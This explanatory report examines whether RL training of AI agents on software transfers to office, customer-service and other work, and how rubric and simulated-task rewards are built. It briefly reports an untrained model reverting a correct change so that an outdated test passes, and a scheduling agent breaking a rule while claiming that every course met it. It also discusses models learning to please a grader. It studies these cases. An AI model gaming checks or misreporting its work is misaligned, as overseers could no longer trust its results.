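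None of these tests involved an agent doing a job, but one proposed benefit of code applies directly to agents. They act by writing tool calls, which are short messages in a strict format of brackets, quotation marks and named values. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of small models, suggests that code-heavy pretraining helps with tool calls because source code is full of these patterns and ordinary prose contains few of them. Code also gives a model a huge number of examples of opening brackets being closed. This skill would carry over to any agent, but the transfer is modest, because a bookkeeping agent that always writes valid commands can still enter the wrong figures.

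### Practice on bug fixes, tested on mathematics

RL experiments address the question more directly, since RL has driven much of the recent progress in coding. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on GitHub bug reports. The model received a report with the relevant files and wrote a fix in a single reply, so it was not yet working as an agent. Because running every project's tests would have been expensive, the reward was a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the fix matched the programmer's own, or −1 if the reply was in the wrong format.

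Wei and colleagues then tested the model on five kinds of task that it hadn't practised, and concluded that it had acquired general reasoning skills. Three of the five were other kinds of programming:

| Test | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HumanEval+ | Writing short functions | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions | Using code libraries | 28.4%, 29.1% | 28.4%, 29.1% |
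| CRUXEval, two versions | Working out what a program does | 60.5%, 61.9% | 71.6%, 75.5% |
| MATH, strict scoring | Contest mathematics | 63.2% | 73.7% |
| MATH, lenient scoring | Contest mathematics | 70.9% | 73.7% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 86.5% | 86.8% |

Almost three-quarters of the apparent gain in mathematics came from following a formatting instruction. Strict scoring requires the model to write its result after the word "Answer", but before training the model often put it in a box instead. When Wei and colleagues accepted either form, the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8.

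Formatting also complicates the measurement of the bug-fixing gain. Given the right files and one attempt, the model fixed 5.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before training and 34.8% afterwards. But only 12.2% of its fixes were in a usable format before training, compared with 95.6% afterwards. Using these raw scores, the transfer ratio is 2.8/29.4, or about 0.10, for mathematics and 0.01 for general knowledge. If the untrained model makes 20 attempts and submits the most common usable fix, it scores 16.6%. This reduces the bug-fixing gain to 18.2 points and raises the ratio for mathematics to 0.15.

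The RL training at least left the model's other abilities intact. Wei and colleagues trained a second version by imitation, using fixes written out step by step along with general coding and conversation data. That version did worse than the original model at writing short functions, using code libraries and answering general-knowledge questions. RL on one narrow task seems to harm a model's other skills less than imitation does, which makes it easier for a developer to add software practice without weakening those skills.

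### An agent trained only on software

Cao and colleagues tested transfer between different kinds of agent work. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, only on software tasks. The model made about 64,000 attempts at 4,500 tasks, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 39.4%.

They then compared it with the original model on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), WebArena (website tasks) and BrowseComp-Plus (questions answered by searching a fixed collection of documents). Some Terminal-Bench tasks are themselves software engineering, while others are system administration or security. Each transfer ratio below is the gain on that test divided by the 15-point gain on software. The last column shows how far a measured gain would typically differ from its true value by chance.

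| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Transfer ratio | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench | 80 | 13.75% | 16.25% | 0.17 | 5.6 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 18.1% | 19.4% | 0.09 | 1.9 points |
| WebArena | 812 | 15.8% | 17.0% | 0.08 | 1.8 points |

The standard errors come from the usual formula for the difference between two percentages. If a model succeeds on a share p₁ of n tasks before training and p₂ afterwards, the error is

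√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

On Terminal-Bench, the model solved 11 of 80 tasks before training and 13 afterwards. That difference could easily be luck, and the gains on the two larger benchmarks are also smaller than their standard errors. The gain on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is about five times its standard error.

Pooling the three benchmarks, weighted by precision, gives an average gain of 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.3 points. The transfer ratio is about 0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.3. So the experiment doesn't show that anything transferred, but it makes a large transfer ratio unlikely for this model. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent. Because both attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task would probably give a narrower interval.

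The pattern is the same when gains are measured in odds of success, which are less sensitive than percentage points to a low starting score. The odds doubled on SWE-bench Verified but rose by only about 9% on each of BrowseComp-Plus and WebArena.

Cao and colleagues are more optimistic, and say that the model "generalizes effectively" to the other benchmarks. The best support for this is that the model began taking more steps per task. Its average rose from 18 to 25 during software training, and from 3.7 to 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, which it had not practiced. It may have learned to keep looking for longer and done the same in document search, although the extra steps seldom led to a correct answer.

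Training might transfer more with a larger model. Qwen3-32B solved less than a fifth of the tasks on each of the three benchmarks, and persistence helps little when a model can't do the individual steps. The training also allowed at most 50 steps per task, so it gave the model little practice at very long tasks, where good habits should matter most.

### Xiaomi and DeepSeek report opposite results

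Two developers have tried something similar on a much larger scale. In its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, Xiaomi describes training its model with RL in about 120,000 coding environments. Xiaomi says this made the model better at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning as well as coding, and concludes that agent training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities".

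DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that training agents only on code and search tasks did not improve their scores on three tool-use benchmarks, but RL on office-like tasks that another agent had generated did. One of the benchmarks, τ²-Bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In the other two, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, an agent works through standard connections to outside services such as GitHub and a web browser.

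| | Xiaomi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Model with software practice | MiMo-V2-Flash after RL on code | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| Compared with | The supervised model it started from | The supervised stage of a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Agent practice | Coding, including command-line jobs and web design | Coding and search |
| Tested on | Other agent tasks, mathematics, general reasoning | Three tool-use benchmarks |
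| Reported result | Broad improvement | No improvement |

Xiaomi's comparison is better designed because it follows one model through its training, while DeepSeek compared two models that were trained differently. V3.2-Exp had also been through RL on reasoning problems and human preferences, which could have helped or harmed its tool use. The other model had probably already learned some tool use by imitation, because DeepSeek trains specialist models in several fields, including general agent tasks, and uses their work as examples for the main model. Training on code and search could therefore have improved V3.2-Exp's tool use without giving it an advantage over the other model.

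Xiaomi's own results, however, give some reason to doubt how broad the improvement was. When the company combined its specialist models, it used the best model for each benchmark to teach the main model. For SWE-bench Verified, the teacher was a specialist trained with RL. For MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, three tests of knowledge and reasoning, Xiaomi lists the main model as its own best teacher. If the coding specialist was a candidate, it can't have beaten the main model on any of the three. Xiaomi also justifies its method by citing a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse, and this would be much less of a problem if practice on code reliably improved everything else.

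The two findings could both be correct if software practice teaches some skills and not others. A coding agent learns to work through a problem and check the result, which should also help with mathematics. It gets no practice at applying an airline's refund rules while a customer keeps changing her mind. Xiaomi may have measured mostly skills that coding teaches, and DeepSeek mostly other skills. But Xiaomi also reports improvement on other agent tasks, so this explanation works only if those tasks were closer to coding than DeepSeek's were.

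DeepSeek also ran its experiment in what it calls non-thinking mode, in which the model acts without first writing out its reasoning. For the finished V3.2, this mode makes little difference to fixing software but a large difference to tool use:

| Benchmark | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 77.2% | 80.3% |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6% | 45.9% |
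| MCP-Mark | 26.5% | 38.0% |

DeepSeek left written reasoning out of its experiment for a good reason, to isolate the effect of its artificial tasks from that of long reasoning. But this choice makes the experiment less informative about code. If the transferable part of coding practice is a better way of reasoning about the next step, a test without written reasoning would miss most of it.

Scale could also matter. Xiaomi used almost five times as many coding tasks as DeepSeek lists for V3.2, and they were more varied. About 30,000 came from technical questions on Stack Overflow and similar sites, and others were web-design tasks. A model trained on this mixture has less opportunity to learn tricks that work only on GitHub issues, but "code" is also a less precise description of what it practised.

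Each company had a reason to emphasise the result it reported. Xiaomi was arguing that more RL on agent tasks brings broad gains, and DeepSeek that developers need its artificial tasks because code and search aren't enough. Neither result is a good basis for a numerical transfer ratio. Together with the small gains that Cao and colleagues measured, the results are consistent with software practice helping somewhat with closely related reasoning but adding little to an agent's handling of customers and unfamiliar services. Training a single starting model on code alone and testing it in both modes on all of these benchmarks could show whether this is right.

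### Transfer within software

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from tests that stay within software. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code with RL on 1,700 tasks, of which 1,000 asked for changes to a repository and 700 for some result produced on the command line. They then tested it on six coding benchmarks and found gains of 4.7 to 20 points:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points | 95% interval |
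|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Some of the individual gains are uncertain. Even the largest, on SWE-Marathon, is only four more tasks out of 20. But the gains taken together are very unlikely to be luck. Mehta and colleagues estimate an average gain of 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once because they share most of their tasks.

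What the model learned carried over to unfamiliar tests. Four of the benchmarks came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks, and two of the benchmarks used harnesses that the model hadn't trained in. SWE-Marathon tasks involve building complete systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours, far longer than any task in the training set. So training on shorter software tasks can help with much longer ones, which is part of what supporters of general autonomy expect.

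The same results show how much a transfer ratio depends on the choice of test. SWE-Bench Pro is closest in format to the repository tasks, yet the gain on DeepSWE was 2.6 times as large. The untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, so a little more thoroughness turned many of them into passes. The same learning might have produced no gain on a test that the model was far from passing.

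For tasks that the model solved only after training, Mehta and colleagues also read its earlier and later attempts. One task had 20 requirements, and the eighteenth was that two functions be part of a particular object. Before training, the model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere, and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place and passed every test. Another task was to stop web pages from shifting as they loaded without losing anything visible. Before training, the model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components. After training, it first noted what had to stay.

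The trained model was also better at finding ways to check its own work. One task was to write a program that unpacks compressed files, on a machine with no compressed files to test it on. The model wrote a compressor to create some, then checked that unpacking each one restored the original file.

Mehta and colleagues conclude from such cases that the model had gained "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge. These habits would be valuable for an accountant or a lawyer, and their absence caused many of the failures on OSWorld 2.0. But the cases come from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, so they were bound to show improvement. They also can't show how often the model still drops a requirement on the tasks it fails.

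The habits also differ between experiments. Kimi's typical number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98, while the model that Cao and colleagues trained took more steps than before. RL may correct whatever the starting model does badly, which could be giving up too soon in one model and taking unnecessary steps in another. If so, what transfers to other work will depend on the model's existing weaknesses as well as the tasks it practises.

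Even between similar kinds of software work, some of the apparent transfer may come from direct practice. Cao and colleagues trained only on repositories and saw almost no improvement on Terminal-Bench. Mehta and colleagues included 700 command-line tasks in their training and saw large improvements on later versions of that benchmark. The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if agents need to practise each kind of work.

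Other researchers also tend to measure generalisation within software. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 37,300 workspaces from records of earlier coding agents' work. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate a stronger model's solutions to new tasks in those workspaces. Some training examples were long sessions in which a simulated user added requirements, complained about faults or changed her mind. The model gained 11.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 13.8 on a benchmark of successive requests to change a program. Skill in responding to a client's changing wishes might carry over to office work, but both benchmarks consist of programming tasks.

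Mehta and colleagues tested their model only on the six coding benchmarks. Surge AI also publishes DAYJOB, so it could run the trained and untrained versions of Kimi on DAYJOB's tax and healthcare assignments. If the trained version learned a general way of finishing work, it should miss fewer of the criteria on those assignments, even without practice in tax or healthcare. Surge AI has already tried transfer in the opposite direction, by training a model on office work and testing it on software.

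## Does training on other work improve agents at software?

A model trained on software may get better at other work only because it writes better scripts. Training a model on other work and testing it on software rules out that explanation. If practice with spreadsheets and calendars makes a model better at fixing bugs, the model must have learned something besides programming, such as how to finish a long task. Software would then be only one of several kinds of work that teach this skill.

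### An experiment with 363 office tasks

Surge AI ran this experiment, which Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, on 363 office tasks, none of which was software engineering. The tasks fell into 27 categories, such as editing spreadsheets, scheduling, web research and managing files, and a program checked the results against several criteria. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. Ritchie and colleagues broke one of them down into 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep.

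The original model rarely finished these tasks, so RL alone would have had few successes to learn from. The model therefore began by imitating 3,000 high-scoring attempts that Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, had made at the same tasks. It then practised the tasks with RL, earning a reward based on the share of criteria it met.

A companion paper, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, adds results on τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench 2 for the same trained model:

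| Test | Kind of task | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 held-out tasks | Office work like the training tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long jobs with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Writing correct tool calls | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
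| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is unlikely to be luck, because the benchmark has 731 tasks and the standard error of the gain is about 2.2 points. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks and could easily be luck. Toolathlon is a less independent test than the two software benchmarks, because Surge AI's training tasks reused some of Toolathlon's tools.

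The transfer ratio from office work to SWE-Bench Pro is 5.8/17.5, or 0.33, well above the ratio of about 0.09 from software to other agent work in Cao and colleagues' results. But the model solved only 4 of the 40 held-out office tasks before training and 11 afterwards, so the office gain has a standard error of about 8.5 points and the ratio is very uncertain. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so they don't show that skills transfer more easily to software than from it.

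### Four behaviours

Ritchie and colleagues think the model learned to keep a long task on track, an ability they divide into four behaviours. To show what can go wrong, they give the example of an agent that must recommend which of a company's software subscriptions to renew, renegotiate or cancel.

| Behaviour | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Forming the right immediate goal | The agent converts every contract to a monthly cost and overlooks an annual contract that renews next week |
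| Building an accurate picture of the situation | It counts only human logins, so a tool that automated accounts use heavily looks idle |
| Keeping to the overall goal | It cancels a cheap tool to meet the budget and breaks a connection that another tool needs |
| Verifying the result | It trusts a list from the finance workbook, which omits subscriptions that staff bought on their own cards |

One pair of cases shows the third behaviour in both kinds of work. In an office task, the agent had to plan a student's schedule using only second-year courses. Before training, it noted that STAT1010 was a first-year course, but then chose it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester and reported that every course met the rule. After training, it chose a valid course and moved another to fix the overload.

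In the software task, the agent had to change a program that reads PowerShell data so that it would preserve characters such as line breaks. The untrained model did this correctly, but then ran an old test that checked that the program removed a final line break, and undid its change to pass the test. The trained model recognised that the test was written for the old behaviour and kept its change. In both tasks, the untrained model gave up a requirement it had already understood in order to fix a smaller problem.

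Surge AI compares the trained model to a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings and comes back better at reviewing code. The cases make this kind of improvement plausible, but they don't show how common it is, because Ritchie and colleagues examined 103 tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, and published the clearest examples.

Of these tasks, 77 came from SWE-Bench Pro. The net gain there was only about 42 tasks, so if all these figures come from the same runs, the trained model also failed about 35 tasks that the original had solved. The figures may come from different runs, because Ritchie and colleagues count 12 newly solved held-out tasks, but a score of 27.5% on 40 tasks means the model solved only 11.

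### Changes in how the model programs

Measurements across all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid this selection problem:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts that included a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| How far into an attempt the first test came, if there was one | 70.8% | 62.0% |
| Attempts with further edits after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Share of retrieved text the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
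| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

The increase in testing is the best evidence that the model learned a general habit. Its training contained no software tests to run, but the model had to check spreadsheets and documents, and it may have started checking code the same way. The trained model also read about as much as before, with less repetition, and wrote much shorter changes. Shorter changes aren't always better, but hundreds of unnecessary lines leave more room for mistakes.

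The share of attempts that included a test rose by about 36 percentage points, while the share of tasks solved rose by only 5.8. Most of the extra testing therefore didn't turn a failure into a success, much like the extra searching in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

### Other explanations for the gain

Qwen may have learned some of its new habits from Kimi K2.6 rather than from office work. Kimi had presumably already been trained on a good deal of programming. If that training taught Kimi to check its work, and Kimi then did so in the office tasks, Qwen could have picked up a software habit by imitation. Surge AI didn't measure the effects of imitation and RL separately.

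Some of the training was also closer to programming than the term "office work" suggests. The companion paper by Mehta and colleagues lists terminals among the tools in the tasks, so the model could have become better at running commands and reading their output without learning to manage goals.

The reward also included direct credit for effort. An attempt that met less than half the criteria could earn 0.05 for each tool call, up to six calls, plus 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. The attempt received either this total or the share of criteria it met, whichever was higher. An attempt that met one criterion in ten could therefore score 0.40 instead of 0.10. A model that learned to keep going and hand something in would do better on many agent benchmarks. That improvement would still be transfer, but of a simpler habit than the four behaviours. Surge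 AI didn't train a version without this incentive.

It also did not train the same model on an equal amount of software work. The closest comparison is the coding experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which training on 1,700 software tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 4.7 points. Office work raised Qwen's score slightly more, but Qwen started at 20.5% and Kimi at 60.1%. Qwen originally ran a formal test in little more than a third of its attempts, so it had an obvious weakness to correct. A leading coding agent that already tests its work might gain much less from training on office work.

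All of these results come from one model and one training run. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in them, since office tasks would be worth more to its clients if training on them improved coding too.

A smaller experiment at Alibaba provides some independent support. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a grid game with scrambled controls. The model had to find out which letter moved it in which direction and write itself a note for the next round. Afterwards it also did better at simulated terminal tasks, such as moving files. The researchers urge caution about the cause of this improvement. They had wanted to teach the model to use what it learned on one task in the next, but it did no better on later terminal tasks than on earlier ones.

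### Losses from training in one environment

Training on other work can also make an agent worse. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B in one of four text environments and then tested it in the others. The environments were ALFWorld (simulated household chores), WebShop (an online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory). The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first trained it to imitate both expert solutions there and its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

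The table shows the results from that starting point, averaged over three runs. The last four columns give success rates in the environments each model hadn't practised during RL.

| RL environment | Gain there in points | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
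| Sokoban | 35.7 | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

All twelve scores in the other environments fell, by 4.4 points on average. The average gain in the trained environment was 36.3 points, so the transfer ratio was about −0.12.

Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. Surge AI's model may have mostly avoided them because its training tasks were varied. A trick that works in one spreadsheet program helps with only a few of the model's 363 training tasks, whereas a trick for ALFWorld helps with every task in that environment. Even so, performance got worse when Surge AI repeated RL on the same office tasks a second and third time.

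Liu and colleagues found that training in a more realistic environment didn't necessarily preserve other skills better. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less damage to other skills than training on ALFWorld's realistic chores. The amount of information the agent had to read at each step and the amount of planning the tasks required matched the results better than realism did. The researchers measured information in characters and planning by the number of steps an agent took, counting each failure as the maximum of 50.

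| Environment | Characters per step | Steps per task | Rank for preserving other skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and three of them barely differ in the number of steps. SciWorld might also have ranked first because the model learned least there. Liu and colleagues tested this by training for longer on Sokoban and SciWorld. The model lost an average of 4.7 points elsewhere after gaining 68.4 on Sokoban, compared with 6.7 after gaining 60.6 on ALFWorld, so the amount learned doesn't fully explain the ranking.

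Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of extra information directly, by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in about half of the training attempts. This raised the combined score in the unseen environments in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33%. An agent that has to ignore distractions seems to rely less on the quirks of one environment. They didn't run a similar test for planning, so the evidence there is only correlational.

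Large codebases contain a lot of irrelevant text, and changing them can take many steps. If both properties matter, training on software should also improve agents at other work, even work as different as handling tax files. But the small gains that Cao and colleagues measured suggest that these properties aren't enough by themselves.

Written reasoning also affected transfer. After training on ALFWorld, the model succeeded at 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it reasoned step by step during training and testing, but at 1.0% if it acted without reasoning. Its gain on ALFWorld was large either way. This is another reason to give less weight to DeepSeek's negative result, which came from models that didn't write out their reasoning.

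### Small gains in a similar experiment

A similar study found small average gains instead of losses. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models in one environment at a time, from a set of five that included WebShop and ALFWorld. The larger, 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41.5 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of about 0.08.

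Results for individual training tasks varied widely around the average. Training on answering questions with a search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every step, and the model apparently came to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

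Skills therefore transferred between environments that required similar behaviour, even when their subject matter differed. This would explain why practice at checking spreadsheets might help an agent check programs.

It is not clear why Liu and colleagues saw losses everywhere while Xi and colleagues mostly saw gains. The two groups used different models, and Liu and colleagues' model had already trained in some of the environments, so it had recently learned skills that it could lose. But Xi and colleagues also trained models in one environment after another and found little forgetting. For example, one model's WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3 after further training on a crafting game.

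The Chinese developer MiniMax reports more trouble with training in sequence. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) says that gains in one domain weakened performance in domains the model had trained on earlier. MiniMax therefore mixes reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at every stage. Mixing them may produce better models, but then no one can tell from a finished model how much its coding practice contributed to its other skills.

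### Suppressed skills

A model that stops showing a skill may still have it. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4% on a test of tool calls, but Goedel-Prover-V2 scored almost zero, even when explicitly told to use tools.

Chung and colleagues then trained a version of the specialised model on only 100 examples in which an agent searched a library of theorems and used what it found in a proof. Its score on general tool calls rose to 83.8%, although the examples contained no general-purpose tools. A hundred examples of one narrow task couldn't have taught the model to use a wide range of tools, so the earlier mathematics training must have suppressed the skill without erasing it.

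Some forgetting may happen even within a single training run. Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, saved 100 versions of a small model as it practised answering questions by searching Wikipedia. The last version solved 2,808 validation questions, but 4,553 were each solved by at least three of the 100 versions. Luck probably explains part of this difference. If every version had an independent 5% chance of solving a question, there would be an 88% chance that at least three of them solved it. But when Bian and colleagues trained the best version of each of three models to imitate earlier versions on questions where the earlier ones did better, average scores rose by 2.6 to 7.4 points. The models had therefore lost some useful behaviour during training.

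These results suggest another interpretation of Surge AI's experiment. Qwen3.5-122B was pretrained on a vast amount of code and may already have learned enough to fix many of the bugs it failed on. Ritchie and colleagues themselves suggest that office practice made it apply existing knowledge more reliably. If so, office training can improve coding only as far as the model's existing knowledge of software allows, and software practice can improve tax work only as far as its knowledge of tax allows. Models have probably been trained on far fewer tax files than public programs, so there would be less tax knowledge to apply more reliably.

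## Can agents be trained on work that has no automatic test?

If practice on office tasks mainly helps a model apply what it already knows, a developer who wants a better tax agent will probably have to train it on tax work. The hard part is grading the agent's attempts. Software comes with tests, and if that is why agents do better at it, the gap should shrink as developers build checks for other work. They are trying to do this by inventing tasks that a program can check and by writing criteria for a model to apply.

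### Invented tasks with exact checks

DeepSeek's trip-planning task is one of thousands that an agent wrote without human help. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the procedure:

1. The agent receives a category of task, such as planning a trip, and a workspace with a command line and a search tool. It finds or invents the data it needs and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools for using the database. The trip planner has 15, including one that lists a city's hotels and one that submits the finished plan.
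3. It writes an easy task and two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The solving function can't read the database directly, so the task must be solvable with the tools alone. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent rewrites one of the functions.
4. It makes the task harder in stages, updating both functions and adding tools where necessary.
5. DeepSeek discards any task that its model fails in all of 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

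The trip task is hard to solve because the choices affect one another. An expensive hotel on the second day, for example, restricts the choice of restaurants and attractions. With ten cities, each with ten hotels, 20 restaurants and ten attractions, there would be about 40 quadrillion possible three-day plans, but checking one takes a few dozen comparisons. A good planner doesn't search them all, because choosing a cheap hotel on the second day removes most of the restrictions.

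An agent can write tasks that it usually can't do. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, the model that wrote them succeeded 12% of the time on its first attempt, and GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time. Training only on these tasks improved tool use on benchmarks where training on code and search had not helped.

However, step 3 shows only that the checker accepts one good answer, so it may also accept bad ones. Ye and colleagues guarded against this in their coding tasks by confirming that the tests failed when the feature was missing. DeepSeek describes no equivalent step, so some of its checkers may reward plans that break the rules.

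### Turning criteria into a reward

A program can't check whether medical advice is sound, but a doctor can list what sound advice should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, usually of seven or eight criteria. The model in training answered the question 16 times, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

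reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

A software test is the special case with a single criterion.

One question concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a total dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the paper's weights to two invented answers, one that calculates the total correctly but recommends giving all of it, and another that gives the safe dose without explanation.

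| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Safe dose, unexplained |
|---|---:|:---:|:---:|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Met | – |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | – | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | – | – |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | – | – |
| Uses the patient's figures accurately | 0.7 | Met | – |
| Says the test results call for caution | 0.3 | – | – |
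| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | – | – |
| **Reward** | | **0.32** | **0.19** |

The dangerous answer scores higher than the safe one. Training would still favour a complete answer over both, but it would push a model that can't yet produce one towards the dangerous answer. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the grader the whole rubric and having it assign an overall score, so that one failure can outweigh everything else.

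They tested the trained models on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has criteria written by physicians:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---:|
| Grader's overall impression | 23.9% |
| Grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

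Rubrics helped, and a model could write them about as well as physicians once it had a good answer to work from. But GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. A multiple-choice science test is less prone to this problem, and on it the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on overall impressions by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. These experiments all used single written answers and did not involve agents.

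### Practice with simulated customers

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents. A large model generated 15,096 tasks for people in many occupations, each with its own tools, a workflow and some forbidden actions. It then made the instructions vague and gave the missing details to a simulated user, which revealed them only when asked. Another model generated the tools' replies and kept a record of them so that the same request always got the same result. Otherwise, identical actions could earn different rewards by chance.

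A grader model scored each attempt by averaging the share of subgoals completed and the share of required questions asked. An attempt scored zero if the agent did anything forbidden. One task is to produce a weekly newsletter for an elderly person's family. The task has seven subgoals, such as finding a quotation and describing a photograph, and five required questions. An agent that completes six subgoals and asks four of the questions scores (6/7 + 4/5)/2, or 0.83. If it transcribes a voice message without first confirming that the recording is at most 90 seconds long, it scores zero.

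Lyu and colleagues added about 4,000 mathematics and search tasks with known answers, then trained Qwen3-8B on different parts of the mixture. The first three columns cover the parts of τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, and the last covers a test of tool use over several rounds of conversation.

| Training | Airline | Telecoms | Shop | Tool use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
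| Mathematics and search | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| The same, plus invented tasks with full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| The same, plus invented tasks with missing details | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

These gains are more convincing than those on HealthBench because both benchmarks check exactly whether the agent left the records in the right state. A model that had only learned to please its grader would not have improved. Training on mathematics and search alone produced about 10 of the 22 points gained on average, which is evidence of transfer from checkable work to customer service. The invented tasks added almost nothing until the agent had to ask for information. Messy conditions may be much of what makes office work hard, and developers can evidently simulate some of them. However, τ²-Bench also has a simulated customer, so it resembles the training more closely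 than a real job would.

### The market for expert criteria

Developers don't want to rely on invented tasks alone, so they pay professionals. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on written standards for good work in fields without objective tests. One writer who had lost her job to AI joined a project where several hundred people invented questions for a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

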